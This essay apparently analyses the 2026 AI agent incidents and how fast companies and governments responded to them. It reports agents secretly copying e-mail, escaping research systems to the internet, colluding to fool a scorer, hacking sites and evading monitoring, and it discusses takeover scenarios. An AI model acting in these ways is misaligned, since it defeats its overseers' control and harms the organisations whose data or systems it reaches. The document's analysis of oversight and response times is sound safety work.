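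Disclosure may be getting faster. On 18 November OpenAI reported that only a few weeks earlier one of its agents had written programs that would have secretly copied outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the programs, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI published the case although it was not sure why the agent had written them.

### Which incidents are missing?

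None of the known incidents was a bid for power. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass their test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has called the Hugging Face case a significant loss of control, and said that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI's report does describe agents with administrator powers over part of its research systems. But staff started removing them within a day or so of the alarm on 19 July, so the loss of control was temporary and not a takeover, which is lasting by definition.

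So the delays are a doubtful guide to how long it would take to catch an AI preparing a takeover. Such an AI would try harder to stay hidden, and might avoid harming anyone likely to complain. On the other hand, few people were looking for this kind of behaviour before July. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old records, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That is more than the 59 incidents on Manifold's list, although one incident can affect many organisations.

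The search continued to turn up serious cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October the company disclosed incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. The evidence was presumably already in its records, so better searching could shorten *n* considerably. The disclosures also suggest that other companies might find more incidents if they looked as hard.

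Outsiders revealed some incidents that OpenAI had not. In early September journalists reported that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon (2026) reported it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Like the maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code during AISI's exercise, these outsiders could see something the developer had missed or kept quiet about.

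Incidents that nobody has found also distort the median, so 70 days is probably too low. An incident from August 2026 that takes a year to come out is not on Manifold's list yet. If 20 incidents from the same period are still hidden and all have very long delays, the true median would be the 40th-shortest delay on the present list instead of the 30th.

Some agents may have been able to hide their actions. In October METR and Redwood published the results of a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. If an AI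 had used such a weakness well, no list of incidents would include it.

### What did the companies do?

OpenAI halted training twice in three months, the first time after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August the company said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside evaluators' hacking tests and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

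OpenAI's second halt followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That would mean the pause started on the day of the incident, but Condon places the decision five days later, just after OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal government websites. On either date, OpenAI paused training less than a week after the incident, whereas in the summer it took about two months to shut down the model after the messages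 were first seen.

In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI acted on this warning sign before the public had access to the model, as critics of the sudden-takeover scenario hope developers will.

The pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they may seem. Even a company with a one-month lead, like OpenBrain in the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, could stop for 11 days without losing that lead. Companies have therefore shown that they will stop when they lose little by it, but not that they would stop for six months while a competitor overtook them. Shelving a finished model is a bigger sacrifice, though the developer can still use what it learned from building the model.

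Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI to tell them what it was doing. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. In the meantime, a foreign government deciding whether to slow its own developers would have been working from old information.

### What did governments do?

In June, before the Hugging Face attack, the American government ordered a voluntary scheme to examine advanced models ahead of release. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, a team to check that these work, outside evaluation and audits. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing".

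He had already made clear that he did not intend to slow the industry down. Condon quotes him saying that the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes", because it leads China and wants to stay ahead. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. In the same week, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers.

In October Trump set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk reports that Clayton wants a system for reporting incidents promptly and thoroughly, and that the task force is considering making reports compulsory. Clayton said that companies are responsible if their products hack somebody, but also that the government should not hold developers back.

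The task force had 120 days to produce its recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

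State governments have been more aggressive. California filed a complaint against OpenAI in mid-November and is one of a dozen states suing the company, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Arizona's attorney general confirmed on 18 November that her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over signs that agents had entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). Industry sources told Reuters that no bank had been affected (*US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*, 2026), so it is not yet clear what happened. A lawsuit can punish a company and discourage others, but it rarely stops anything within weeks.

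How long a response takes therefore depends heavily on who has to respond. The table compares several responses from 2026 with an international treaty.

| Response | Counted from | Carried out | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI takes one service offline | Alarm on 5 July | 5 July | Less than a day |
| OpenAI stops the main model in the attack | Link to its agents on 20 July | 25 July | 5 days |
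| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | Incident on 20 September | 20 to 25 September | Up to 5 days |
| US companies adopt minimum controls | Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July | Due 31 January 2027 | 199 days |
| Governments sign a treaty to protect the ozone layer | Scientists report the ozone hole in May 1985 | September 1987 | About 28 months |

A developer can respond within days while the AI is still on the developer's own computers. If copies have escaped, or if several companies' models are under suspicion, governments have to act together. A voluntary agreement that takes half a year would take longer than the warning window in *AI 2027*, but it would fit within the three years of warning that a slowly growing robot economy might give.

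Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. By early April 2020, about three months after China reported the outbreak of covid-19, they had told roughly half the world's people to stay at home. Nobody died in the AI incidents of 2026, and officials who saw them as accidents during tests had little reason to take emergency measures. A warning sign that killed people might produce a much quicker response, but such a sign might also come much later in a takeover, when less time was left to stop it.

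### Would people unite against a hostile AI?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky doubted that people who saw warning signs of a takeover could "nip it in the bud". If hostile AIs went from not fighting to fighting as quickly as people do in a revolution or a civil war, no one could tell from earlier, scattered incidents when the real attempt was about to start.

A commenter objected that people who saw signs of a takeover would also go from not fighting to fighting. They would have a better reason to unite than the sides in a civil war, who want different things, because a takeover would be bad for nearly everyone. But the commenter did not think this was a strong objection, because humanity has a poor record of cooperating on global problems.

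The commenter was right about people's interests, but people also have to agree about what is happening. In September the heads of two leading AI companies looked at the year's incidents and called for a slowdown, while the US president saw the call as an attempt to throw away a lead over China. Neither side wants AI to rule the world, but an AI preparing a takeover could benefit from their disagreement without having caused it. It could also choose when to act, and people would have to react then.

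The commenter also asked why AIs would cooperate with each other, since an alliance between two powerful systems might break down if their goals differed even slightly, and competition between them could give people time to respond. Karnofsky replied that he saw no clear answer, but he thought AIs built in very similar ways were at least fairly likely to share many goals, or to find it easier to work with each other than with humans.

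The Hugging Face attack gives his answer some support. OpenAI intended its agents to work alone, and they ran on more than one model, yet they formed teams within hours of finding each other. Cotra found that some agents risked failing their own test to get information for the group, and that others pressured them to do so. Although many of the agents had different tasks, they shared an interest in fooling the same scorer, and they all came from one company. The case therefore does not show whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate when they wanted different things.

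Karnofsky also expected, correctly so far, that scattered incidents would not make the whole world stop using AI. In November the Daily Caller News Foundation described further complaints about Meta and xAI agents that had tried to get private data without permission, and both companies' agents remained in use. Continuing to use them may be reasonable, since people also keep driving after accidents. But if minor incidents become routine, people may mistake a serious one for another minor one.

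### Does dependence on AI make shutdown harder?

Switching AI off may become harder the longer people wait. Readers of the scenario in which an AI secretly takes over one country argued about this. One expected the large nuclear powers to unite against such a country, much as the Allies did against Nazi Germany. Another replied that those powers would first have to give up AI themselves, which would put them at a huge disadvantage. This reader asked why a political majority for restricting AI would be easier to find once the economy depends on it, if nobody can find one today.

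The first reader answered that watching an AI seize a country, unlike allowing AI research, might justify even an all-out attack. The second reader doubted that anyone would recognise the seizure, and imagined a secretive investment fund, run by an AI, that buys companies and gets them to leave more and more decisions to AI. The decisions improve and the share prices rise. It is hard to imagine a lawmaker proposing to stop this, and nobody could tell whether the AI making the decisions was trustworthy.

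In the timing condition, dependence on AI increases *r* while the remaining window shrinks. A shutdown that a company could manage in five days today might take a government years to prepare once hospitals, banks and armies cannot work without AI.

People can reduce their dependence, though, and American banks have begun to do so since July. Industry sources told Reuters that several banks are limiting what their agents can access and how long the agents can work. One source said that banks are also planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down, which shortens *r* directly. Another said that the Hugging Face attack had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. But all the major American banks still use agents in many parts of their business. Reuters' sources were also unnamed and did not say how well the backup plans would work.

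### How much can a warning change?

Nate Soares argued in 2022, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, that people who hoped a frightening AI accident would make governments act should look at the response to covid-19. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Only a small number of researchers had a stake in that work. If the world could not stop it after such a warning, Soares saw little hope that it would stop AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it.

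The comparison is imperfect because nobody has established that research caused the pandemic, so governments could reasonably disagree about which dangers it revealed. In May 2025 Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until new rules were ready. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began and covered only one country's funding, so it supports Soares's pessimism about speed more than it refutes it.

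Clara Collier, who edits *Asterisk*, is more hopeful. Defending her critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she argued that there is no single level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. She expects a wide range of abilities in which AIs surpass human experts but still could not overthrow humanity on their own. The outcome in that range depends on how people respond, perhaps with the help of other AIs. She contrasted the book with *AI 2027*, where humanity fails for believable human reasons and might have succeeded if people had chosen differently.

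One of her opponents argued that a failed takeover attempt by a weaker AI might teach people something useful, but would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to win. Another pointed out that AIs have repeatedly surprised developers by getting around their safeguards, and asked why anyone should expect developers to get it right the next time.

The agents of 2026 seem to fall within Collier's range, since they could break into a company but nobody thinks they could have taken over the world. OpenAI's record includes evidence for both sides. In early July the company repaired the weaknesses it had found, but within days its agents escaped through others, much as Collier's opponents would predict. By September it was looking for the behaviour itself and stopped training within days. The warnings of that summer clearly improved how companies contain and monitor their agents. They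 did little to slow the development of more capable agents, and Soares doubted that a warning would bring that kind of change.

The improvement may not keep pace with the agents. Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, but feared that it might be the last clear one. It felt to her more than halfway from the simple cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. That operation might recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company gave it more and more work. Eventually governments and armies might depend on AIs that the operation controlled.

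Cotra's six months applied only to the hidden operation, as one reader explained to another who had objected that most ways of taking over the world would not exist in six months. Her "more than half" is an impression, and the later steps could take years or fail. But if she is right about the hidden operation, agents will be capable of it by about the end of February 2027, one month after the companies are due to have minimum controls in place. Those controls would then have to work almost immediately against agents that had learned to hide.

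Cotra also worried that AI companies could cover up such problems. OpenAI gave the investigators access and let them publish, though it could remove confidential information. Wijk and colleagues write that the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again influenced some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions. Lawsuits and criminal investigations give companies another reason to keep quiet. If Clayton's task force makes reporting compulsory, companies will have to disclose the problems they have found, but any they have missed will still go unreported.
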